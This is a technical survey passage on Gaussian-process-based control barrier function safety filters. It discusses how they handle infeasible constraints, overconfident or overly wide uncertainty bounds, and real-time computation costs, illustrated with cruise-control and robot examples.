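RL-CBF handles infeasibility with a slack variable, an extra unknown ξ ≥ 0 that the solver may add to the left-hand side of the constraint, with a penalty in the objective. The program then has a solution whenever the actuator limits allow at least one action.

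How well a slack variable works depends on why no action satisfies the constraint. At σ = 0.4, with a braking limit of 6 m/s², the car's constraint fails only because the brakes are limited. A heavily penalised slack variable makes the car brake at the full 6 m/s², with ξ = 0.92. Full braking is sensible here, and it increases h if b is 0.9.

At σ = 0.5, by contrast, any braking makes the worst case worse, so the same program finds its smallest possible slack, 2, at s = 0. The filter therefore commands no braking. The car coasts out of the safe set in 0.67 seconds and, if nothing changes, hits the lead car after 6.7 seconds. Coasting also provides no direct measurement of b, so the estimate that caused the problem is unlikely to improve.

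RL-CBF avoids this outcome because it assumes that the action's effect is known exactly. Its slack program therefore pushes as hard as it can in the direction that is safe under that assumption. If the assumption is wrong, that direction may be unsafe. Castañeda and colleagues keep the safety constraint strict and allow slack only on a separate constraint that drives the system towards a target.

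When RL-CBF uses slack, it still protects a larger set, but only if the slack is bounded. For the coasting car the slack is unbounded, because the required slack is 6 − h and h keeps falling.

### Measuring the safe direction in advance

A second approach is to collect data before the constraint becomes infeasible. Data from normal operation may not help much. While the lead car is far away, the filter passes the cruise controller's commands unchanged, so most measurements come from accelerating. The car can then reach the boundary with a good model of its throttle but a poor model of its brakes.

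Castañeda and colleagues' algorithm monitors λ at every step. While λ is below a small negative threshold, the filter works normally. When λ rises to the threshold, the system takes a sufficiently large action along the eigenvector, with the sign that increases h, and adds the resulting measurement to the GP. This action satisfies the tightened constraint because λ is still negative at that point. The algorithm also records data at regular intervals to improve performance.

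The theorem states that the system stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. Besides a valid error bound and a valid h, it assumes that:

- λ is negative at the start, because of either a good nominal model or some initial data.
- L_g h is never zero, and neither is its estimate along the trajectory.
- A new measurement never makes the estimated effect of the old test direction exactly zero.
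- The model, h and the proposed controller are smooth enough.

The proof also covers only an initial period, of unspecified length, during which the system's equations have a unique solution.

In a cruise-control simulation with errors in the car's mass and rolling resistance, the car started at 20 m/s, 100 m behind a lead car doing 14 m/s, and tried to reach 24 m/s. With no prior data, the algorithm kept the car safe but occasionally braked briefly to test the brakes, even when the lead car was far away. A version that skipped these tests and took measurements only at regular intervals reached a point where no action satisfied the constraint, and it became unsafe. With a suitable initial data set, the algorithm needed no brake tests. Most of the performance loss therefore came from the lack of prior knowledge about the brakes.

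The second simulation had four state variables and two actions, steering and acceleration. A vehicle had to visit targets around a circular obstacle while moving twice as fast as its nominal model predicted for a given speed reading. The nominal filter let it enter the unsafe region. The learning filter, which started with no data, kept it out by steering it away and slowing it down whenever λ reached the threshold. These are individual trajectories, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't establish a failure rate.

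*Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* (Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in earlier methods of this kind. The test action may have to be arbitrarily large, and the triggers may come infinitely often in a finite time, which no computer can handle. The paper's method applies to systems with a single action whose effect has a known sign and a known minimum size. It extends to several actions if each has its own channel.

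Their feasibility condition is that the estimated effect of the action exceeds its error bound, which for the car again means σ < 0.45. They require a new measurement when the ratio of the estimated effect to its error bound falls to a chosen trigger level, 1.2 in their simulation. If the filter's action is then too small to be informative, they increase it in the safe direction until one measurement is enough to raise the ratio to a higher target, 1.7 in the simulation. The ratio can change only at a limited rate, so the gap between the two levels guarantees a minimum time between measurements.

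The printed proof omits one step. It makes the error bound at most the minimum effect divided by 1.7. But the estimate may fall below the true effect by as much as the error bound, so this guarantees only that the estimate is at least 0.7 times the error bound. Dividing by 2.7 instead fixes this but requires a larger test action.

For the car, the size of the test follows from the GP formulas. To reduce the standard deviation of b from σ₀ to σ₁ with one measurement, the braking command must satisfy

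s² ≥ (σ_d² + σ_n²)(1/σ₁² − 1/σ₀²)

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the drift and σ_n that of the noise. Suppose σ₀ = 0.5, the known minimum gain is 0.5, and the noise is 0.1 m/s². The corrected target requires σ₁ = 0.093. If the slope is known, braking at 1.1 m/s² is enough. If the slope is uncertain by 0.25 m/s², the test has to be 2.9 m/s², because a single measurement cannot separate a weak brake from a downhill road.

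Lederer and colleagues also simulated cruise control, starting with one data point. The car stayed safe and used 116 measurements. It took none after about 13 seconds, when it had nearly settled behind the lead car. A version with periodic updates and no enlarged test actions lost feasibility after about 6 seconds and then violated the constraint.

Their theorem holds with probability 1 − δ for each interval between updates. Adding the failure probabilities gives a lower bound of 1 − Nδ over N intervals. The simulation used δ = 0.01, so over 116 updates this lower bound is zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the run as a whole. A δ of about 0.00009 would restore 99% confidence. Because the error bound grows slowly as δ shrinks, this change would increase it only modestly.

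They also prove a version for a controller that acts only at fixed times. When it acted every 0.01 seconds, the simulated car kept a longer gap and never reached its target speed, even with the lead car far away, because the stricter constraint turned some of the test actions into braking. At 0.0001 seconds, the car behaved almost the same as in continuous time. This version requires a limit on the action, and the limit must be large enough to allow every correction. The simulation allowed a wheel force of 20,000 N, which in their model gives an acceleration of between 12 and 36 m/s², more than real tyres could produce without losing grip.

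### Exploring after the constraint fails

Both event-triggered methods need a known safe direction at the start. Capone and colleagues remove this requirement. Their GP can have a zero prior mean for all of f and g, so at first it predicts that the system does not move and that no action has any effect.

The method borrows from bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. A standard strategy is to play the machine with the highest plausible payout. Either the payout is good, or the gambler learns that the machine was overrated. Here the payout is ḣ, and the GP gives a lower and an upper bound on it for every action. The algorithm repeats these steps:

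1. If some action has a lower bound on ḣ above −α(h) + ε/2, apply the filter as usual, with this slightly stricter constraint.
2. Otherwise, apply the action with the highest upper bound on ḣ for one sampling interval Δt.
3. Measure ẋ, update the GP and check again.

For the car at σ = 0.5, the upper bound on ḣ is −6 + 3.42s, which is highest at full braking. The slack program gave zero braking with the same model and state. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² and measures its deceleration to within 0.1 m/s², σ falls to about 0.02. If the mean stays at 0.9, the original tightened constraint then requires only 1.28 m/s² of braking.

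The upper bound is a convex function of the action, so with box-shaped actuator limits its maximum is always at a corner. Exploration therefore pushes every actuator to one of its limits. Capone and colleagues expect these actions to be acceptable because they are the safest under an optimistic view, but braking fully at every test could still be unpleasant for passengers and strain the machine.

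The safety theorem rests on a margin ε. At every state, some permitted action must satisfy the true barrier condition with at least ε to spare:

max ḣ(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x)) + ε

The system must also start with α(h) ≥ ε, and the designer must know a limit on how fast the state can change. The formula for β requires its usual noise and smoothness assumptions. Under the theorem's conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never leaves the safe set and stops exploring after a finite number of measurements.

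The proof first shows that the system can need only a limited number of exploratory measurements. When the filter has no solution, the lower bound for the chosen action is at most −α(h) + ε/2. Some action actually achieves −α(h) + ε, and the chosen action has the highest upper bound of any action, so its upper bound is at least −α(h) + ε. The two bounds are at least ε/2 apart, so the system takes every exploratory measurement where the model is still quite uncertain. The total information available about a smooth function grows too slowly for this to continue indefinitely. After at most N measurements, the filter has a solution everywhere in the safe set.

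The second half of the proof concerns the time available. Once α(h) is below ε/2, any action that passes the filter makes h rise, since ḣ ≥ −α(h) + ε/2 > 0. Only exploration can then bring the system closer to the boundary. In one interval, α(h) can fall by at most L_α L_h L_ẋ Δt, where L_α and L_h are the largest slopes of α and h, and L_ẋ is the greatest speed of the state. The system therefore makes at least ε/(2L_α L_h L_ẋ Δt) measurements before α(h) can fall from ε/2 to zero. This number has to exceed N, so

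Δt < ε / (2 L_α L_h L_ẋ N)

The theorem as printed has Δt greater than ε/(L_α L_h L_ẋ N), which reverses the inequality and omits a factor of 2. A longer interval would give fewer measurements before the system reaches the boundary, and the last step of the proof works only with the corrected form.

In the cruise-control simulation, with a sampling interval of 10 microseconds, the filter often had no solution at first. After about 6 seconds it no longer needed to explore, and h stayed positive for the full 100 seconds. In the quadrotor simulation, the controller's model included how position and orientation follow from velocity and rotation, but not how the motors affected the motion or how the ground altered the thrust. The controller used two barrier functions, one for altitude and one for staying inside a sphere, and alternated between them when exploring. It regained a solution after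 about 2 seconds, and the quadrotor then hovered for the rest of the 50-second run.

Each of these simulations started with ten data points, used only to fit the kernel's hyperparameters. On a real robot, someone would have to collect those points safely, and a poor fit would invalidate the error bound. The quadrotor's thrust limit was also very high, at about 1,500 times the acceleration of gravity. With that much thrust, the quadrotor can recover from almost any altitude error once the model gives the correct direction to push.

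Capone and colleagues compared their bandit rule with random exploratory actions in 100 simulations from different starting states, repeated at several sampling rates. Both methods failed in some runs at low sampling rates, but the bandit rule failed less often on both the car and the quadrotor. The paper plots the failure rates but doesn't give figures in the text. Random actions are an easy baseline because half of them accelerate the car. A more demanding comparison would be a fixed rule to brake hard whenever the filter has no solution, which requires only the sign of b, something a car's designer knows.

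### How an uncertified action can be safe

Exploratory actions are not individually certified as safe, so any of them may violate the barrier condition, and the δ in the theorem does not limit how often this happens. With a zero prior mean and no data, the upper bound on ḣ is the same for full throttle as for full braking, so the rule may well select full throttle first.

Forward invariance requires h to stay non-negative along the whole trajectory. The barrier condition is sufficient to ensure this, but a brief violation is harmless if h starts large enough to remain non-negative. Suppose the car tries the throttle at 3 m/s². With a true gain of 1, ḣ = −11.4, so h falls by about 0.1 mm in 10 microseconds but by 1.1 m in a control period of 0.1 seconds. With ε = 0.5 and α(h) = h, the strip reserved for exploration is 0.25 m deep, so a single wrong guess held for 0.1 seconds could take the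 car out of the safe set.

In *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023) obtain the margin ε by enlarging the safe set. If h satisfies the ordinary barrier condition with α(h) = ah, then h′ = h + ε/a satisfies the same condition with a margin of ε. The theorem then protects the set h′ ≥ 0, where h can be as low as −ε/a. For the car with a = 1 and ε = 0.5, the gap may be up to half a metre shorter than the original rule allows. The designer must therefore choose an original rule that leaves at least that much room before a collision.

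Enlarging the set works only if suitable actions exist throughout the larger set. Exploration could produce an accurate model of the overloaded car with weak brakes, but the car might still be unable to slow down in time.

When the designer knows roughly what the actions do, event-triggered collection requires less of the system than bandit exploration does. Its test actions satisfy the tightened constraint, so it does not have to reserve a margin inside the safe set for mistakes. A nominal model with a mean braking gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4 is good enough to start, since the mean exceeds twice the standard deviation. Bandit exploration is for the rarer case in which even the direction of the action's effect is unknown. Its guarantee depends on sampling fast enough to correct a wrong guess within the margin.

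## When the uncertainty estimate is too small or too large

In practice the error bound comes from a fitted kernel, a guessed norm and a finite data set, so it can be too small or too large. If it is only slightly too small, the barrier function limits the damage.

### How far a small miss can take the system

Suppose the true system misses the barrier condition by at most ε at every moment:

ḣ ≥ −αh − ε

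The proof for an exact model needs one change, which is to add ε/α to h before differentiating:

d/dt [e^(αt) (h + ε/α)] = e^(αt) (ḣ + αh + ε) ≥ 0

Therefore h(t) ≥ −ε/α + e^(−αt)(h(0) + ε/α). A system that starts in the safe set may leave it, but h never falls below −ε/α. The slack lemma of Cheng and colleagues uses the same algebra in discrete time, with η in place of α, but there the violation of the barrier condition comes from the filter's slack rather than model error.

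In the car example, suppose the true offset is 0.3 m/s² but the model gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, perhaps because all the data came from a level road. The model's error is then six standard deviations. With a multiplier of 2, the filter allows for an offset of up to 0.1, so it brakes at 1.21 m/s² where the slope requires 1.41. The shortfall of 0.2 m/s², times the 1.8 seconds in the headway rule, gives ε = 0.36 m/s, so with α = 1 the margin h can fall to −0.36 m. If the driver keeps asking for more speed, the car leaves the safe set after about 2.5 seconds and settles at a gap of 24.8 m instead of 25.2 m.

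Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes it as a relation between the largest disturbance along a trajectory and how far the trajectory can stray from the safe set. In the pendulum example of *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022), the lowest possible h is −κM²/(4α), where M is the largest disturbance and κ is a tuning function of h. If the designer chooses a smaller κ, the worst possible violation shrinks but the controller becomes more conservative.

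The limit −ε/α is useful only if ε is small along the whole trajectory, and some errors grow with the state. If the brakes deliver 80% of their modelled effect and the filter applies only the braking its constraint requires, the error is 0.2(w − h), where w is the closing speed. This error is 0.4 m/s at a closing speed of 6 m/s with 4 m to spare, and 4 m/s at a closing speed of 20 m/s on the boundary.

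At relative degree 2, the bound on the violation is the error divided by both constants, α₁ and α₂. If ψ₂ ≥ −ε, then ψ₁ ≥ −ε/α₂ and h ≥ −ε/(α₁α₂). Under the rule of a fixed 5 m distance, with both constants equal to 0.2 and the same unmodelled 0.2 m/s², the violation can reach 0.2/0.04 = 5 m, which is the entire required distance. A car that starts 40 m behind, closing at 6 m/s, leaves the safe set after about 13 seconds, and the gap then shrinks towards zero.

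The derivation no longer holds when the brakes saturate, even if the model is perfect. The earlier car needed to brake at 11.1 m/s² from 30 m/s. If its brakes can only deliver 6 m/s², h falls to about −7 m before it recovers. How far h falls depends on the closing speed and the brakes, not on α.

The derivation also uses the barrier condition at states where h is already negative. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) therefore requires its condition to hold on an open set that contains the safe set, and only for disturbances below a fixed limit. A learned model is likely to be least accurate outside the safe set, because the filter has kept the system from collecting data there. If the boundary is a wall, any violation is a collision, so the designer has to place h = 0 some distance in front of the wall.

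The usual probabilistic guarantee does not cover any of this. When an error bound with confidence 1 − δ fails, the theorem does not limit how far the error can exceed the bound, so ε has to come from other knowledge about the system.

### Length-scales fitted to too little data

Fitting a GP's hyperparameters to n measurements usually means maximising the log marginal likelihood:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ_n² I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σ_n² I) − (n/2) log 2π

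The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises flexible models. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) explain in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* why maximising the likelihood can be overconfident when data are scarce. The likelihood then falls only slowly away from its maximum, so length-scales much shorter than the chosen one would fit the data almost as well. If the chosen length-scale is too long, the standard deviation grows too slowly with distance from the data.

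Clustered data have the same effect. A car that has only driven at around 20 m/s has no data that would favour a short length-scale. In the earlier example, with ℓ = 5 m/s and one measurement at 20 m/s, the standard deviation at 30 m/s was 0.50 m/s². With ℓ = 50 m/s it is 0.14 m/s², although the car has never driven at 30 m/s.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche measured how often test outputs in four standard data sets fell more than √2 (about 1.41) standard deviations from the predicted mean. If the Gaussian model were correct, this would happen 16% of the time.

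| Data set (training points) | Ordinary GP | Fully Bayesian GP | Repaired band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (850) | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Robot arm (10,000) | 97% | – | 1% |
| House prices (50) | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| House prices (450) | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Atmospheric CO₂ (50) | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine quality (200) | 4% | 4% | 1% |

The robot arm, with 21 inputs, is the closest of these to a control problem, and the ordinary GP's uncertainty band was almost useless there. Noise may explain part of that result. As the paper describes it, the test compares a band for the noise-free function with recorded outputs that contain noise. More training data narrows the band but doesn't remove the noise from those outputs.

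The fully Bayesian GP averages over many hyperparameter values. The repair is more cautious because it uses the standard deviation for the shortest length-scales in a range that contains 95% of their probability distribution. The proof also requires a larger multiplier, which includes the term 2‖y‖/σ_n to cover differences between the predicted means. For 100 measurements of about 0.3 m/s² with noise of 0.1, this term alone is 60. Capone, Lederer and Hirche considered such values impractical and ran their tests with the small multiplier, so the proof does not cover the band that did well in the table.

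A GP length-scale that is too long is more harmful than one that is too short. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* tested a GP with a length-scale of 0.5 on 50 functions drawn with a length-scale of 0.2, using 10,000 noisy data sets per function. The band missed the function in more than a fraction δ of the data sets for 2 of the 50 functions at δ = 0.1, and for 13 of them at δ = 0.0001. With the two length-scales swapped, the band contained the function every time. When the test functions were instead built as sums of kernel functions, a GP length-scale that was too long caused no excess violations, so a simulated test can easily miss the problem.

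According to the printed theorem, the error bound remains valid unchanged if the length-scale is too short. This needs a correction, because the same function can have a larger norm under a shorter length-scale. With one input, shortening the length-scale from 0.5 to 0.2 increases the norm by a factor of at most √(0.5/0.2), or about 1.6, so the norm bound B has to grow by the same factor.

A second theorem in that paper accounts for a wrong kernel by widening the band according to the largest difference between that kernel and the correct one. The wider band always contained the function, but its average width was about 95, for functions whose values lie between −2 and 2. *Mean Square Prediction Error of Misspecified Gaussian Process Models* (2018) requires only a set of candidate kernels, but it bounds the mean square error, whereas a barrier constraint needs a bound on the worst-case error.

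### Other causes of overconfidence

Dry friction changes too abruptly for a smooth kernel to fit, whatever its length-scale. If friction changes a joint's acceleration from +0.3 to −0.3 when the joint reverses, a smooth GP predicts about 0 at the reversal. With plenty of data nearby, its uncertainty band is narrow and excludes the true values on either side.

*Learning Piecewise Residuals of Control Barrier Functions for Safety of Switching Systems* (Aali and Liu, 2024) simulates cruise control on two road surfaces with different grip and rolling resistance. The nominal model had a third of the car's true mass. With one GP for both surfaces, the car broke its headway rule after about 15 seconds, two seconds earlier than with the nominal filter and no learning. With a separate GP for each surface, it kept the required headway. These results come from a single simulated drive, and the method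 requires knowing where the surface changes. It also collects its data by letting the car run until it becomes unsafe and then refitting the model.

Underestimating the function norm has a similar effect. When Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with the theoretical multiplier and the correct norm of 10, no run was unsafe. With the norm set to 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although δ = 0.01 allows only about 100. Their Lipschitz-based alternative uses the GP only to choose where to search, so the multiplier affects performance but not safety. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* argues, however, that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm, which matters when the constant has to come from data.

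Old data can also make a GP overconfident after the dynamics change. Suppose the car records 100 measurements on an uphill road, where the offset is −0.3 m/s², and then 100 more at the same speed on a downhill road, where it is +0.3 m/s². If the measurement noise is 0.1 m/s², the GP's mean is then about 0 and its standard deviation about 0.007. The true offset is more than 40 standard deviations from the mean, and every further measurement makes the standard deviation smaller.

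Errors in the training values can also make the uncertainty estimate too small. Aali and Liu compute ḣ from successive values of h, which amplifies sensor noise just as computing acceleration from speed readings does. Engineers often smooth such a signal, which makes the errors of neighbouring readings nearly equal. If ten readings share the same error but the GP treats their errors as independent, its standard deviation can be too small by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2.

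### Recalibrating from observed errors

A filter can compare its predictions with what happens and adjust its uncertainty bound, instead of trying to rule out each cause of a wrong bound in advance. Adaptive conformal inference does this with very few assumptions. It requires no kernel or norm, and the dynamics may change while the system runs.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to a filter that uses a learned Hamilton-Jacobi value function instead of a barrier function with a GP. The value function estimates how close the system will come to an obstacle if it takes the best actions from now on. The filter follows the task policy while the predicted value of that policy's action stays above a threshold, and otherwise switches to a learned safe policy.

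One step later, a new observation shows how much too optimistic the prediction was. The program stores this error and computes a quantile q of all errors so far, which it adds to the threshold. The quantile's level is 1 − a_t, and a_t changes at every step:

a_{t+1} = a_t + λ(a − miss_t)

Here a is the miss rate that the user will accept, λ is a learning rate, and miss_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded q and 0 otherwise. In one experiment, a was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Each miss lowered a_t by 0.04, which made the filter more cautious, and each success raised it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one prediction in five misses.

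The theorem limits the average miss rate over T steps. It differs from a by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + λ) / (λT)

With a₁ = 0.2, this bound is 17/T, or 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 points after 1,000. The theorem would allow a miss at every one of the first 21 steps.

Meeting the target miss rate over the long run does not rule out a safety violation at any given moment. After a long run of accurate predictions, a_t can climb to 1, and it then takes 25 misses in a row to return it to zero, where the filter uses only the safe policy. At ten steps per second that takes 2.5 seconds, as long as the car on the unmodelled slope took to leave its safe set. Misses can also cluster in the most dangerous situations. A car that spends four fifths of its time on an open road could predict perfectly there, fail every time it approaches another car, and still meet a 20% target miss rate.

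Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee. It concerns the learned value function, which may be wrong about which states are safe. They also do not assume that the safe policy is perfect.

In experiments, the adaptive threshold still clearly improved safety over a fixed one. The first experiment used a simulated car that steers around two obstacles. Its value function was trained at constant speed, and some tests then varied the speed at random between zero and twice the training speed. In those tests, the learned value fell below the safety threshold on 3.8 of about 600 steps per run with a fixed threshold and on 2.0 with the adaptive one. In a harder navigation task, the fixed threshold gave 140 unsafe steps out of 1,000, and the adaptive one gave 36 at a = 0.2 and 20 at a = 0.1. Both filters greatly reduced the number of goals reached, from 5.9 per run for the unfiltered policy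 to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one at a = 0.1.

A barrier filter can use the same update to set its error bound, but it needs a fallback for when a_t gets close to zero. At that point q becomes infinite, and no action satisfies the barrier constraint with an infinite error bound. The switching filter handles this case by switching to its safe policy.

### Where excess caution comes from

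Bounds become too wide mostly because proofs replace unknown quantities with their worst possible values. For example, doubling B, the assumed bound on the RKHS norm, as a precaution can nearly double the error bound.

Using the Lipschitz constant of h can also make the safety margin larger than necessary. The bandit exploration method of Capone and colleagues multiplies the model's uncertainty by this constant, L_h, which is the steepest slope of h anywhere, instead of by the slope at the current state. Suppose h is the distance to a stationary obstacle minus the braking distance, D − v²/12, for a car that can brake at 6 m/s². At 5 m/s, h falls by 0.83 m for each extra metre per second of speed. At 30 m/s it falls by 5 m, so if that is the top speed, L_h is about 5.1. At 5 m/s, the filter then subtracts about six times as much as the error in the car's acceleration requires.

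The multiplier β adds more conservatism, because in the usual formulas it includes the information gain, which rises as data arrive and offsets part of the fall in the standard deviation. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* replaces the information gain with a determinant computed from the measurements actually taken. With 50 measurements, the multiplier was 4.2 at δ = 0.1 and 4.9 at δ = 0.0001. When the kernel was correct, the band contained the function in every repetition, even at δ = 0.1, where the theorem guarantees only 90%, so the bound was still somewhat conservative.

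With a correct mean, a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s² and a multiplier of 2, the car settled 0.18 m inside the boundary, leaving that much of the safe region unused. This distance is proportional to the multiplier, so it would be 0.96 m for a multiplier of 10.7 and 216 m for the older formula's 2,400.

In tighter spaces, the same caution makes a robot take detours or stop. Suppose a robot controls its velocity directly, with α = 1 and an error bound of 0.5 m/s on its motion towards each wall of a corridor. It needs at least 1 m of spare width to pass, because with less, no velocity satisfies both tightened constraints. If the corridor leaves 0.8 m, the robot has to find another route or stop, even if its true error is close to zero.

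A robot that never enters the corridor never collects the data that would shrink the bound there. Fiedler and colleagues describe the same problem in SafeOpt, where a norm that is much too large can stop exploration. Solving it requires better prior knowledge or deliberate test actions.

### Which error an operator can detect

An operator can usually see the effects of a bound that is too wide. The car stays farther back than it needs to, the robot stops in front of an open corridor, or the filter corrects nearly every proposed control input. If a log of predicted and measured values of ḣ shows that the errors over thousands of steps never exceed a tenth of the bound, the bound is probably wider than necessary at the states the system has visited. A smaller bound could still be unsafe elsewhere.

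A bound that is too narrow is harder to notice because the car seems to perform well, following closely and braking late as a well-tuned car would. Only the prediction errors can reveal the problem before the car leaves the safe set, and whether they appear early enough depends on the cause. On the unmodelled slope, the measured offset averages 0.3 m/s², but the band extends only to 0.1. With noise of 0.1, the average of ten readings is accurate to about 0.03. At ten readings per second, a monitor could therefore raise an alarm after one second, 1.5 seconds before the car would leave the safe set. Weak brakes give no such warning because the first evidence appears when the car has to brake for the vehicle in front.

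## Computing the filter within the control period

An error bound protects the system only if the computer can evaluate it before the next action is due. Robot controllers often run at 100 to 1,000 Hz, which leaves 1 to 10 ms per step. In that time, the computer has to read the state, evaluate h and its gradient, compute the GP's mean and standard deviation, and find the nearest safe action.

Fitting hyperparameters and adding measurements can usually happen in the background while the filter keeps using the previous model. If that model's error bound is still valid, the delay reduces performance but not safety. The exceptions are event-triggered learning and bandit exploration, which need the newest measurement to keep the filter's optimization problem solvable or make it solvable again.

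### The cost of an exact Gaussian process

The GP formulas contain the inverse of the N × N matrix K + σ_n²I, where N is the number of measurements. The computer factorises this matrix once per data set, in about N³/3 operations. Each mean then takes about N operations, because the weights on the measurements don't depend on the current state. Each variance takes about N² operations. The times below assume 10¹⁰ operations per second, roughly what one desktop processor core achieves with well-optimised code.

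| Measurements | Factorisation | One variance | Matrix size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 × 10⁵ (0.03 ms) | 10⁴ (0.001 ms) | 80 kB |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁸ (33 ms) | 10⁶ (0.1 ms) | 8 MB |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10¹¹ (33 s) | 10⁸ (10 ms) | 800 MB |

With 10,000 measurements, the arithmetic for a single variance takes the whole 10 ms control period at 100 Hz, and reading the 800 MB matrix from memory at 20 GB/s takes 40 ms. Fitting hyperparameters repeats the factorisation for every candidate value, so trying 50 candidates takes under 2 seconds with 1,000 measurements and almost half an hour with 10,000. If the effect of the action is also uncertain, the filter needs the whole matrix Σ(x), which for four actions takes about five times as much work as one variance.

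Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2023) timed complete filter steps in *Constraint-Guided Online Data Selection for Scalable Data-Driven Safety Filters*. With 12,765 measurements, each filter step took 238.3 ms for a simulated walking robot with ten state variables and four motors. With 6,957 measurements, it took 60.4 ms for a real cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole. The target for both was 25 ms, and the delay stopped the cart-pole from swinging its pole up properly.

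The optimisation problem does not grow with the data. With one constraint, no action limits and uncertainty only in the drift, the closed formula takes a few multiplications, whereas a cone program needs a solver. Choi and colleagues do not report solver time separately, but with less data the cart-pole's whole step took 11.8 ms, so the solver took less than that. This is fast enough for 40 Hz, but it does not show that the solver could run at 1,000 Hz.

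Lederer and colleagues avoid the cone program when there is a single action. They bound the errors in the drift and in the action's effect separately, so the uncertainty grows in proportion to |u|. Under their feasibility condition, the constraint then reduces to one linear inequality with a closed-form solution. For the car with uncertain brakes, this method is as conservative as using the box of possible parameters, and both give a limit of −1.89 m/s².

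### Using fewer measurements

A rank-one update adds a measurement to an existing factorisation in about N² operations. The update is exact, so it leaves the guarantee unchanged, but N keeps growing. *Personalized Rehabilitation Robotics based on Online Learning Control* (2021) notes that such updates typically become too slow for learning inside a control loop. On the processor assumed above, if a robot stores one measurement per step, the update would take longer than the control period after about 100 seconds at 100 Hz, and after about 3 seconds at 1,000 Hz.

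Cheng and colleagues limit N by keeping only the latest 1,000 or so measurements, about one second of experience at 1,000 Hz. A GP fitted to part of the data is still an exact GP, but its error bound is wider wherever it has lost information. The usual frequentist bound covers one growing data set, whereas a sliding window produces a new set at every step, each with its own chance of failure. Covering all 3.6 million data sets produced in an hour raises β only from 2.7 to 2.9 in the earlier example, because β depends so little on δ.

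Choi and colleagues store every measurement but use only a few at each step. To keep the filter feasible, the algorithm scores each stored measurement by how much it reveals about the action's effect in the direction that the model predicts will raise h fastest at the current state. If the car's initial standard deviations are 0.25 for the drift and 0.1 for the brake gain, a measurement at the same state while braking at 5 m/s² scores 4.6 times as high as one at 0.5 m/s², and a measurement taken while coasting scores zero.

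The algorithm selects the measurements with the highest scores but skips any whose correlation with one already chosen exceeds a threshold, because the best-scoring measurements are often near-copies of each other. In a small test system with 180 measurements, increasing the selection from 5 to 20 by score alone barely reduced the uncertainty. The threshold in that test was 0.95. The case for the method is mainly experimental. A theorem gives a lower bound on the information in the selected set, but for 20 measurements and this threshold, the bound is only 0.3% of the sum of the squared scores.

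Selecting 30 measurements cut the walking robot's average computation time per control step from 238.3 to 22.9 ms, and selecting 40 cut the cart-pole's from 60.4 to 11.8 ms. The walking robot's average was under the 25 ms target, but with a standard deviation of 4.4 ms, about a third of the steps would miss the deadline if the times were roughly normally distributed. Missed deadlines do no harm in a simulation, which can pause until the computation finishes. The cart-pole's standard deviation was only 0.75 ms, so it had time to spare.

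The algorithm selects measurements using both the state and the measured values, so a rigorous error bound would have to hold for every subset it might choose. There are about 10⁹¹ ways to choose 30 measurements from 12,765, but adding up the failure probabilities of all these subsets would raise β only from 2.7 to about 4.2 in the earlier example. Choi and colleagues instead tune β and the hyperparameters by checking how well the bound covers the training data, with δ = 0.01. This check is useful but does not guarantee that the bound holds at new states.

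### Approximating the Gaussian process

Another option is to divide the data among many small GPs arranged in a tree. Each new measurement goes to one leaf, and a full leaf splits in two, so no single GP becomes large. *Networked Online Learning for Control of Safety-Critical Resource-Constrained Systems* (2022) reports that this method updates at up to 1 kHz and that its computation grows only with log N. The method's uniform error bound assumes that the unknown function is a draw from the GP prior. Memory use still grows, and an hour of measurements at 1 kHz would fill at least 36,000 leaves of 100 measurements, whose matrices would occupy 2.9 GB.

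Inducing points summarise a large data set by the function's values at a few chosen inputs. With M inducing points, each variance takes about M² operations instead of N². But the approximate standard deviation can be too small, so a bound proved for exact GPs does not carry over. FITC, a standard inducing-point method, assumes that the measurements are independent once the values at the inducing points are known. Suppose there is one inducing point, and all 100 measurements are taken at another input, where the function's value has a correlation of 0.8 with its value at the inducing point. With negligible noise, the exact standard deviation at the inducing point is 0.6 times its prior value. FITC gives 0.07 times the prior value, because it treats the repeated measurements as independent evidence about the value at the inducing point.

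The placement of the inducing points also matters. In the small test system of Choi and colleagues, the cone program often had no solution when FITC used 20 points on a fixed grid, and the controller failed to stabilise the system. With 20 points chosen by their selection algorithm, the controller stabilised it. In *Real-Time Adaptive Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes in High-Order Uncertain Models*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2024) learn the hyperparameters first, then update a single inducing point from new samples while the robot runs. They combine this model with a high-order barrier filter and derive a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the safety specification.

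In *Computation-Aware Learning for Stable Control with Gaussian Process*, Cao, Capone and colleagues (2024) count the approximation error as additional uncertainty. They replace the exact matrix inverse with the conjugate gradient method, which refines an approximate solution step by step and can stop at any time. Their variance is the exact GP variance plus a term for the unfinished computation. This total equals the prior variance before the first iteration and the exact GP variance after N iterations. Stopping early therefore gives a wider error bound that is still valid.

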